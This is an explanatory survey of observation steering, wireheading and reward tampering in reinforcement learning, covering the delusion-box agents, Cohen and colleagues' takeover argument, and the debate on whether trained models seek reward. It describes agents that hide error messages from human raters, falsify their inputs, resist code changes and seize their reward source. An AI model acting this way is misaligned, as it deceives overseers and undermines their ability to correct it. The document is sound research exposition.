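# Agents that steer their own observations to raise their reward

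## How a reward can depend on what the agent chooses to observe

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that it gets a high reward, a number that stands in for something a designer wants done. Usually another piece of software computes the reward from an observation, such as a camera image, the report of a test run, the error in a prediction, or sometimes a grade the agent has given its own work. Many agents have some control over those observations. For example, they may move the camera, pick the document or write the note that the scoring program later reads. Such an agent can raise its reward either by doing the job or by changing what gets observed.

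The standard example is a fictional office robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The robot's job is to clean up messes, and it earns reward for not seeing any. It can get this reward by cleaning or by shutting off its camera. The paper also lists other ways: the robot might cover a mess with something its camera cannot see through, or hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about a new one. If the designers instead reward the robot for each mess cleaned, it can make messes in order to clean them.

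### States, observations and two rewards

The state s is everything about the world that matters to the problem: where the dirt is, where the robot is, and how full its battery is. At each time step the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards count for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10.

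In the simplest version of the theory, the agent sees the whole state. When it sees only part of the state, as a robot with one camera does, theorists use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. After taking action a, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a), where s′ is the state the world is now in. The observation depends on the action as well as the state, so the same dirty room produces one image after "look" and a different one after "shut eyes".

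*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) distinguishes two rewards in this setting. The implemented reward, R̃(o), is the number the agent trains on, and it depends only on the observation. The intended reward, R∗(s), is what the designer cares about. It depends on the true state, and the agent never receives it. The observation channel is whatever carries information from the state to the inputs of R̃, such as a lens, a log file or a retrieved web page.

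A made-up example shows how much the two rewards can differ. Suppose the implemented reward R̃ is 1 for every image without a mess, the intended reward R∗ is 1 for every step in which the room is clean, and cleaning takes five steps, during which both rewards are 0. With γ = 0.9, the robot that cleans gets a return of 0.9⁵ × 10, about 5.9, under both rewards. The robot that shuts its eyes at once gets 10 in implemented reward and 0 in intended reward. Raising γ does not remove the advantage of shutting the eyes, which approaches five steps' worth of reward as γ approaches 1. Cleaning faster narrows the gap but never reverses it. Capping the reward does not help either, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out. In this example, a cap fails because the robot with its eyes shut never gets more reward per step than a robot with its eyes open in a clean room.

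Amodei and colleagues noted that, in principle, some reward defined on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. For a cleaning robot that closes its eyes, that reward would have to take into account that the floor was dirty when the eyes closed and that nobody has swept since. Constructing it uses the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the exact calculation as "wildly intractable". Designers therefore settle for a simpler reward, such as one for seeing no mess in the camera image.

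### Replacing, generating and selecting

Observation steering means raising the implemented reward by influencing that reward's inputs in ways that do not serve the intended reward. It can be unintentional, and it can happen in three ways.

An agent can replace its input with a different one. For example, a robot that closes its eyelids sees black instead of the room. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

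Generating means acting so that rewarding inputs appear. For example, a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans might tip over a bin and sweep up the contents. Its camera works correctly and accurately records the robot cleaning up a real mess.

An agent that selects its observations leaves every input true but chooses which ones it sees. A cleaning robot, for example, might park itself facing the one corner it has swept. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives a current example from programming agents that train on bugs from public software projects. Engineers usually build such a task by copying the whole project, reverting it to a date before the fix, and later running hidden tests on what the agent produces. Some agents search the environment for the real fix instead of working one out. The fix they find is authentic, so the tests pass. Whether this counts as steering depends entirely on the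 intended reward, because a copied fix is enough for someone who only wants the bug gone but useless to someone who wants to train or measure problem-solving.

Some cases fall between the categories. Throwing a sheet over a mess physically changes the room, but it affects what the camera shows in much the same way as doctoring the image.

### Why a narrow definition misses the television

One could try to define the problem using O alone. Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects observations only through the state, so that O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′). They formally define wireheading as choosing an action that is not task-focused in order to exploit the observation channel. This definition is precise, lends itself to proofs, and covers replacement well.

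Suppose an agent whose reward is surprise is in a maze with a television and a remote control. When the agent presses the button, the channel changes. The channel is part of the world, so the action has changed s′, and the camera records the screen as it would anything else. The dependence of O on a plays no role here, so the button press counts as task-focused behaviour under the narrow definition, even if the agent stays at the television forever and never explores the maze.

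The problem extends beyond the television example because the person who writes the model decides what the state includes. If s includes the position of the robot's eyelids, then shutting them is a change of state like any other, and the robot is task-focused too.

Everitt and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. A camera shows whatever is in front of it, even when the agent holds a picture in front of the lens. They therefore looked at how the input relates to the features that matter for the task, such as where the dirt is, and defined tampering as pushing this relationship outside the range the designer intended. Holding up a picture is tampering by this definition, but turning the head is not. Watching the television doesn't count as tampering either, because its pictures are accurate. The agent has instead gone to a state that the reward function overvalues, which they class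 as gaming the reward.

The wider definition, with its three ways of steering, covers all of these cases because it does not depend on the mechanism. But this also means that nobody can decide a case by inspecting O or the agent's code. An agent that does its intended task changes the inputs too (a clean floor looks clean), so one has to know the intended reward and check whether it also rose. Designers of curious agents often want something as loose as "explore", so some cases involving these agents will stay arguable.

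### Whose input, and how the steering comes about

The robot's camera both supplies the reward and guides the robot around the desks, so blocking the camera would also make it harder for the robot to get around. Everitt and colleagues observed that this shared use somewhat reduces the incentive to corrupt the input, because the agent may need the information. When the evaluator has a separate view, the agent no longer has this reason to hold back, since it can interfere with the evaluator's view and leave its own intact.

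Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out such a case for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of an agent's attempts and their choices become the training signal. In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers by typing commands. Two attempts hit an error, but in one of them the agent redirects the error message so that the system discards it. The human sees only the log and prefers the attempt with the cleaner one. Training then raises the apparent return, meaning the return as judged from the log. Lang and colleagues proved, for observations that follow deterministically from the state, that a policy that maximizes the apparent return but not the true return either makes its performance look better than it is, gives up true return to make a good impression, or does both. A perfect reasoner who knew the agent's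 exact policy would not be fooled, but they call that case unrealistic. Observations in their model depend only on the state, so no agent in it steers its observations under the narrow definition.

An agent can leave people less informed without steering its observations. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant and a human who share the same reward but see different things. They call an assistant's action interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward while giving the human a more informative view. They proved that even an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere, for instance because it can only communicate something it alone knows by choosing what to obscure. Such interference serves the intended reward, so it is not observation steering.

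An agent may learn to steer observations in training or plan to do so at run time, whether the observations are its own or someone else's. The driver-installing agent learned it in training. Attempts with hidden errors scored higher, so training made them more common, and the agent needs no concept of a person reading a log. Another agent might use a model of the world to work out at run time that covering a lens would raise its reward. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal whenever it can cause an event that would raise its observed reward, and they leave open how much reasoning it takes to act on that goal.

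A system can also steer its observations without aiming to. Amodei and colleagues described an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type. Larger type draws more clicks, which the system counts as popularity, so an ad that gets one burst of clicks by chance ends up dominating the page. The clicks then no longer measure which ads are useful. No part of the system represented or sought that outcome, so a search for a plan or for reasoning that shows intent would find none.

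### Inputs, reward functions and people

An agent can tamper with the reward's input, as the robot does when it tapes over its lens, or with other parts of the system that produces the reward. If the robot rewrites the program that turns images into rewards, it tampers with the reward function. It might also influence the office manager whose ratings train that program, which researchers call feedback tampering. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a form of reward function tampering, since it changes the function through the people who train it.

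Influence over people is perhaps the most plausible of these. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe a simulation in which a recommendation algorithm learned to polarise users with its early suggestions and then did better by catering to their polarised tastes. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, gave the example of a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, because an addicted user is easier to predict and please. They argued that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as a signal the agent cannot influence, even though any real source of feedback is in the same world as the agent. These systems change the evaluator's standards, whereas hiding an error, as in the driver example, changes only the evidence.

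As long as the original reward function is in place, it can, at least in principle, penalise an agent for corrupting its inputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that once the agent has replaced the function, the old one can no longer penalise anything. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly distinguishes gaming an incorrect reward function from tampering with the process that computes the reward, and counts interference with the observations as tampering. More accurate reward models might fix gaming, while tampering might require more secure software and hardware.

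### Wireheading and reward hacking

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in their brains would repeatedly press a lever to switch on the current. The rats neglected food and sleep to keep pressing it.

The word "wireheading" comes from these experiments, and authors have extended it in several ways. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it for any distortion between the reward a judge issues and the reward the agent receives, such as a sensor rigged to report 1 whatever happens. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) links it to the delusion box, a device in a formal model that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. Everitt and colleagues apply it to rewriting the reward program or its output. All three uses involve taking control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. By that definition, rigging the sensor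 is both wireheading and observation steering, editing the reward program is only wireheading, and the agent with the remote control is only steering.

Reward hacking, the broadest of these terms, means getting a high implemented reward by a route the designer did not intend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Plenty of reward hacking involves no observation steering. The same textbook mentions a drone rewarded for covering users, which hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low. The drone's coverage is measured accurately, but the designer forgot to account for the battery in the reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort reward hacking into four levels by what the agent exploits, from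 surface features such as answer length to the environment itself. Much observation steering belongs to the environment level, where they list tools, logs, tests and observation channels.

None of these borders is sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into flawed rewards and poorly constrained environments, but notes that the line between them is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose designers notice that cleaning well uses a lot of bleach, so they reward bleach consumption, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. It is correct to say that the designers chose a bad measure, and also that the robot steered the reading on the bleach meter.

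## The delusion box: four ideal agents that can rewrite their inputs

Real agents usually have only partial and awkward control over what they observe. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers the extreme case of an agent that can rewrite its inputs however it likes before it receives them. The paper compares four idealised agents that reason equally well but pursue different things: reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions and knowledge. It argues that all of them except the knowledge-seeker would feed themselves false observations.

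### An agent that considers every computable world

The four agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. AIXI is not given a description of its world, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It discards the programs that its experience contradicts and gives more weight to the shorter ones among the rest. No real computer could run it. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that guarantee helps work out the limits of agents that computers can run.

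The history h is the sequence of observations and actions so far. The agent starts with a belief ρ(q) that program q is the true environment. The total starting belief in the programs that fit the history is ρ(h). In AIXI, a program of |q| bits gets a weight of 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the weight. As the history grows, fewer programs fit it, so ρ(h) falls.

Two more functions complete the agent. The utility function u(h) gives a number to each history, and the horizon function w(t, k) sets how much the agent, deciding at time t, cares about utility at step k. The value of a history and the value of an action are then

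v(h) = w(t, |h|) u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

where |h| is the length of the history. In words, a history is worth its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. An action is worth the average of what might follow it, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each observation is. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

Nothing in these equations refers to the state of the world. Utility depends on the history, and the history contains only what the agent did and what it observed. The four agents differ only in u and w:

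| Agent | Utility u(h) | Horizon w(t, k) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for the next m steps, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t−k), so each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its input correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for the next m steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 at the step m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

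The knowledge-seeker's utility is negative, although the general definition requires a number between 0 and 1. Adding 1 would bring it into range without changing any of the agent's choices.

### Who uses the box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box that sits between it and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the box turns it into the observation o = d(oᵉ) that the agent receives. Each of the agent's actions is a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d is a program sent to the box and aᵉ goes to the inner environment. Initially, d leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment never has access to the program.

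Nobody tells the agent that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough that P(DB), its estimated probability that a delusion box exists, is high enough for their argument to hold.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as one part of the observation, next to other information about the world. It can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and pass on the rest. How sure must it be that the box exists before it tries? Call the average reward without the box r̄. If the agent tries to use the box, it expects at least P(DB) × 1 per step, even if it would get nothing in a world without one. If it does not try, it gets r̄ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without, so it expects at most

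P(DB) r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) = 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄).

Trying is certainly better once P(DB) > 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold rises from 2/3 when the average honest reward is 0.5 to about 0.91 when it is 0.9, because an agent that already gets a high reward has less to gain.

These bounds assume that, in a world without a box, honest work yields the maximum reward and a failed attempt to use the box yields nothing. Both assumptions favor honest work, so the agent may try the box at a much lower probability. If honest work instead yields 0.5 in any world and a failed attempt yields 0.4, the agent tries the box when P(DB) + 0.4(1 − P(DB)) > 0.5, which holds when P(DB) is above 1/6.

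The goal-seeking agent's goal is a condition on its observations. If the goal is a finished tower, any inputs that count as seeing a finished tower satisfy it. Suppose the shortest such sequence of observations takes n steps to display, and actually building the tower takes l steps. Using the box has a value of at least P(DB) × 2^(−n) and building has a value of at most 2^(−l), so the agent will use the box once P(DB) exceeds 2^(n−l), if not sooner. If faking takes two steps and building takes ten, a probability above 1/256 is enough. If faking takes as long as building, this argument doesn't show that the agent would fake the tower.

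The prediction-seeking agent loses utility whenever it is wrong, but each wrong prediction also lets it discard at least half of the possibilities it was still considering. It therefore makes about −log ρ(q) errors in learning that the world is q, where ρ(q) is the starting weight of q. Learning that the world contains a delusion box takes fewer errors than learning which of the many such worlds it is. For example, if worlds with a box have a total starting weight of 1/8 and the true world has a weight of 1/1,024, the agent needs about three errors to learn that there is a box and ten to identify the world. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not, it can have the box output an endless row of zeros, which it will always predict correctly.

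The same numbers give the knowledge-seeking agent a reason to avoid the box. This agent tries to minimize ρ(h) by ruling out as many worlds as it can. Zeros that it told the box to produce can't help it distinguish between worlds that contain the box. If it relies on them, ρ(h) stays at 1/8 or above, while real observations can lower it towards 1/1,024. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which allows for occasional use.

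Ring and Orseau call all these results "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than theorems and proofs. The other three results concern agents that are still learning about their environment, but the argument for the knowledge-seeker assumes an agent that already knows the true environment and can foresee what each action will show it. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly but give no separate argument for it. It also matters that the box runs a program the agent wrote, because random noise would tempt the agent differently. In a simulation in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent stopped exploring to watch a noise source.

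The deluded reward-seeker falsifies only its reward and can still observe everything else, so Ring and Orseau's comparison with human drug use fails on this point. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. More careful reasoning would not stop any of these agents from using the box. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its utility, would use it too, because the box does raise utility as defined. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours redefining utility so that it depends on the agent's model of the environment.

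### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Up to this point an agent loses nothing by deluding itself, because nothing can happen to it while it isn't looking. The second half of the paper removes that protection by letting the environment change the agent's code. A companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), had already let agents change their own code, so that an agent could leave itself unable to pursue its utility. Now the agent's action includes a third part, the code it proposes to run next, and the environment sends back the code that will actually run.

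For comparison Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is the original code and 0 otherwise. They then argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent, under these conditions:

- The environment can leave the agent as it is or turn it into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. No other changes are possible.
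- The agent can see the true reward among its other information, even while the box shows it a false one.
- The agent already knows its environment.

An intact agent can set the box to give a reward of 1 at every step, and the best agent does so. A simpleton gets 0 at every step. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. The best agent and the survival agent also have the same horizon, so given the same knowledge, they make the same choices.

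The condition about seeing the true reward matters because an agent that had to falsify all its inputs would not see threats coming. The equivalence also requires the box to be safe. If someone could unplug it without touching the agent's code, the reward-seeker would have to guard the box as well as itself, and a pure survival agent would have no reason to. Ring and Orseau still think the result extends beyond this special case and that learning agents would approach the same behaviour in the limit.

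A survival agent isn't necessarily curious, either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. A survival agent that believes strongly enough that it is in such an environment will never take that action again, so it won't find out if the environment has changed.

The goal-seeker faces a harder choice, because it must blind itself to use the box. It might first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then delude itself for as long as it needs. Or it might pursue the goal without the box, unless that is dangerous. The prediction-seeker faces a similar choice at every step, because watching for threats means seeing things it may fail to predict.

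The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to stay intact, and Ring and Orseau expect it to be somewhat more timid than before. But they argue that it does not become a survival agent. Their argument uses a similar agent that earns 1 each time its input surprises it. This agent must be intact to be surprised, but staying intact does not guarantee surprises, so it still has to look for them.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This conclusion goes well beyond their argument. The agent behaves as designed because it is designed to learn and do nothing else. A designer who wanted it to clean a floor would have to find a way to make clean floors informative.

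### The wireheading tile

Aslanides's thesis came with AIXIjs, software that runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent searches a maze-like grid for a tile that dispenses reward. A separate blue tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later input carries the largest reward the software can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser until the blue tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the blue tile. From then on, every action yields the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

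Aslanides designed this demonstration more to illustrate the point than to test it, and describes what happens without reporting the number of runs. The agent also heads for the blue tile before it has ever stood on it, so its model of the grid must already include what the tile does. Ring and Orseau likewise assumed that the agent has good reason to believe the box will let it rewrite its inputs.

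Later papers have sometimes dropped the assumption. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". Ring and Orseau show that the agent will use a box once it believes in one strongly enough, but they don't show that it will come to believe in one.

### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

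*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason why an advanced agent would find out that it can rewrite its inputs. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument in plain terms, using an imaginary magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

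Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Reward might equal the number on the box, which Cohen and colleagues call the distal model, μ_dist, or the number that reaches the camera, which they call the proximal model, μ_prox. The two numbers have always been the same so far, but the agent can test which hypothesis is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes μ_dist, and from then on the agent works to control the camera's input.

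The experiment cannot come out the other way. If the designers want the agent to care about the box, they can only tell it so through observations, and each observation is also something the camera saw. Cohen and colleagues put this as the agent being unable to separate the message from the referent, that is, from the thing the message is about. They expect the same in other settings if six assumptions hold:

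1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards μ_dist over μ_prox.
4. An experiment that separates the two is possible, and costs little according to either.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough options for action can probably do it.
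6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test, and the last two concern what happens afterwards. The agent can always use more energy to make it slightly more likely that the camera will go on seeing a 1, for instance by protecting it from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen et al. conclude that an advanced enough agent would compete with humanity for all usable energy, and win. As in Ring and Orseau's survival result, the agent already has the maximum reward and acts to keep it, but here it does so by protecting the camera.

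The assumption about bias is the one I expect readers to doubt, and Cohen himself has described a case where it fails.

An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably favour the idea that reward comes from winning, because a world that is only a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a world with a computer that simulates one. He expects economically useful agents to model the real world, where this advantage shrinks. Cohen and his co-authors also discuss designs that might escape the argument, along with their concerns about each. A myopic agent, which cares only about the near future, may not run the paper test because it would take up too large a share of the time the agent cares about. An agent trained to imitate people might never run the test because people would not.

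### Whether trained agents seek reward

These arguments all concern agents that choose actions by predicting how much reward will follow. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that trained systems need not work this way. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that led to high reward more likely. On this view, reward determines which habits the agent develops, and the agent can do well without any concept of reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* summarises the position as reward "chiseling" context-dependent patterns of thought into the AI.

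Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing and computing at the time, which mostly concerned rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, and it cares about getting rubbish into the bin, it has a reason not to press the button itself. Doing so would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would then reach the bin.

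He granted that AIXI would take over its reward, because it is defined to maximise reward, but denied that AIXI shows what trained systems become. Some learning algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require exploration so thorough that a real agent would destroy itself attempting it. Selecting agents for high reward also doesn't ensure that they want reward, just as evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making it the only thing they want.

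The objection does not apply to many cases of observation steering. Turner accepted that a robot which happened to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot could foresee the consequences. Like that robot, the driver-installing agent that Lang and colleagues described could steer its observations without wanting reward.

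Cohen replied with a kind of task that seems to require attention to reward. An agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must work out during play what produces reward and then do more of it. Defenders of the objection answered that people learn new games from prior ideas of what counts as success. Cohen responded that when reward is the measure of success, pursuing success amounts to pursuing reward. This is convincing for the games, but it does not show that the agent would prefer a doctored score to a real one. That still depends on which model of reward the agent favours, so the dispute returns to the assumption about bias.

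Another reply comes from research on meta-learning, in which training produces a system that itself learns. In one example, an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull left, and if the levers swap, it keeps pulling left until further training changes it. A network that receives its past rewards as input and has trained through many swaps switches levers after a few failures, with no further training. The same policy-gradient method can produce both networks, so the choice of training method does not determine whether the network will track reward.

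*Physics of RL* turns the question into a small mathematical model. Let p be the probability that a system reasons about how to get reward on a given attempt, S its expected reward when it does, and L its expected reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its overall expected reward is

pS + (1 − p)L.

Training favours a higher p whenever S is greater than L. But L also improves with training, and if L catches up with S while p is still tiny, reward-seeking never takes hold. In the simulations, reward-seeking becomes more common as the number of training environments rises, if it helps on average and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific skill does. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs. The simulations contain no trained language model, and the author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic.

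Turner has since changed his mind about the starting value of p. In 2025 he wrote that he had overlooked how much language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which means that training can find thoughts about reward and strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motives plausible, so good scores in training would not reveal which one a system has. There is now some evidence from real models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run followed their beliefs about what the grader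 rewarded more closely than earlier versions did. Turner's prediction, however, concerns seizing control of the reward, which goes some way beyond following a grader's preferences.

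## Rewarding beliefs instead of inputs: the rocks and diamonds example

An agent whose utility depends on what it observes has an incentive to use the delusion box, because the box controls what it observes. In 2012 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, an agent that infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard compared this with caring about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. Watching a film would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

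### Utility from a learned model

Hibbard's agent first picks the model q that best explains its history h. This is the one with the highest value of P(h | q) ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce that history and ρ(q) is again the starting belief in q. The model contains hidden states z that the agent cannot observe directly, such as where the dogs are. The utility of the history is then

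u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

which is the average utility of the possible hidden states, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

The designer cannot write u_q in advance because nobody knows yet which variables the learned model will contain. Instead, the designer writes a specification, such as a description and photographs of a person, and software looks for the part of the model that matches it. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

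One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would not use the delusion box. Every four steps, the environment randomly sets a variable to true or false, and the variable keeps that value until the next draw. The agent scores 1 each time it guesses the next value correctly. If it observes the variable, it gets three of every four guesses right and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent can also make its sensor display any value, but then it no longer sees the real variable and its average drops to 0.5.

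The incentive to keep watching applies only to observations the agent needs. In this example, it has to look once after each redraw and would lose nothing by using the box on the other three steps. Hibbard noted that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model doesn't need to observe anything further. He made his case with two examples and did not prove it for a general class of agents.

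An agent that plans over belief states does not get the same protection if its reward still comes from outside. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes such an agent. If it can rewire its reward to stay at the maximum forever, doing so earns more reward than any alternative.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues studied Hibbard's idea in a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The agent's intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, and it pushes objects by walking into them. It sees only four tiles, above and to the right of its position. The implemented reward is the number of diamonds in the agent's most recent view of the goal area.

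Two special tiles change what the agent sees. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond to its view, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and adding a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the most implemented reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

To find incentives like this one, Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram. Squares in the diagram are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another, while a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward. In the grid, two chains matter:

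- action → positions of the diamonds → observation → reward
- action → pictures on the lens → observation → reward

The designer wants the agent to use the first chain, and the second gives it an opportunity to tamper. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so the second chain does not prove that tampering would raise the reward. Without that chain, though, tampering could not raise the reward.

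A history-based reward depends on every action and observation so far. Since the history includes the agent's visits to the fake-diamond tile, the reward function can withhold reward for observations made after those visits. Everitt and colleagues showed that a history-based reward function can always prevent input tampering if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function rewards the agent for as long as it follows that policy, which in the grid means taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. But a designer who knew those moves could program them directly. A useful history-based reward would have to identify success in histories the designer had not foreseen, which is much harder.

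A belief-based reward, as Hibbard proposed, takes the agent's belief state as its input. In the grid, this state could be a probability for each arrangement of the diamonds. It contains no more information than the history, but it is shorter and includes everything the agent uses to plan.

### One fake diamond, scored twice

Suppose a goal tile is empty and the agent has taped a fake diamond over its view of that tile. Before looking, the agent thought there was a 10% chance that the tile held a real diamond. Under its model, there is a 95% chance that the special tile makes a diamond appear in view whether or not the goal tile holds one.

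The agent would see a diamond if there is a real one, which has probability 0.1, or if there is none and the fake works, which has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. After seeing a diamond, it should assign a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.855), or about 0.10, to there being a real one. An input-based reward gives 1 for this observation, and a belief-based reward gives about 0.10.

The result depends on the model. If the model gave fakes a probability of only 0.01, the same calculation would give 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.92.

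| What the agent sees | Input-based reward | Belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Real diamond through a lens it knows is clear | 1 | 1 |
| Fake diamond, when its model gives fakes a probability of 0.95 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Fake diamond, when its model gives fakes a probability of 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 |

Even with the bad model, an agent that plans ahead would expect to gain nothing from the tape. It expects to see a diamond with probability 0.109 and to receive a reward of about 0.92 if it does, which averages 0.10, the same reward its current belief already gives. The good model gives the same average. In general, an agent's expected belief after looking must equal its current belief, so it can raise its expected reward only by doing something that, according to its model, changes where the diamonds are.

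This argument requires the reward to rise in proportion to the probability. Suppose the reward were 1 whenever the agent's belief passed 0.9. With the bad model, taping the lens would have a 0.109 chance of producing this reward, compared with 0.1 for looking through a clear lens, so tampering would have a slightly higher expected reward. The argument also requires the agent to choose its actions by planning with the model. An agent that learns by trial and error would receive a reward of 0.92 after taping the lens, and training would make taping more common.

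The causal influence diagram does not settle the matter either, because the pictures on the lens still affect the observation, which affects the belief and therefore the reward. Everitt and colleagues rely on the model being accurate, and they give a reason to expect this in the grid. The agent starts with a clear lens and can clear it again later, so a model has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict future observations well.

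### Treating the reward as evidence

Both proposals so far assume that the designer can say what counts as success. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, lets the agent learn this. The agent has beliefs about which utility function is the true one, and it treats each reward as evidence. Although the reward is now only evidence, the agent may still have a motive to tamper with it, because an agent that can choose its evidence may choose evidence for a goal that is easy to achieve.

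Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can reach either a neutral outcome or a loss. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, which scores a loss as 1. Both score the neutral outcome as 0. If the program lost on purpose and fixed its reward sensor at 1, it would become certain that losing is good, because a reward of 1 for losing fits only the mistaken function. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent of this kind makes the same choices as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

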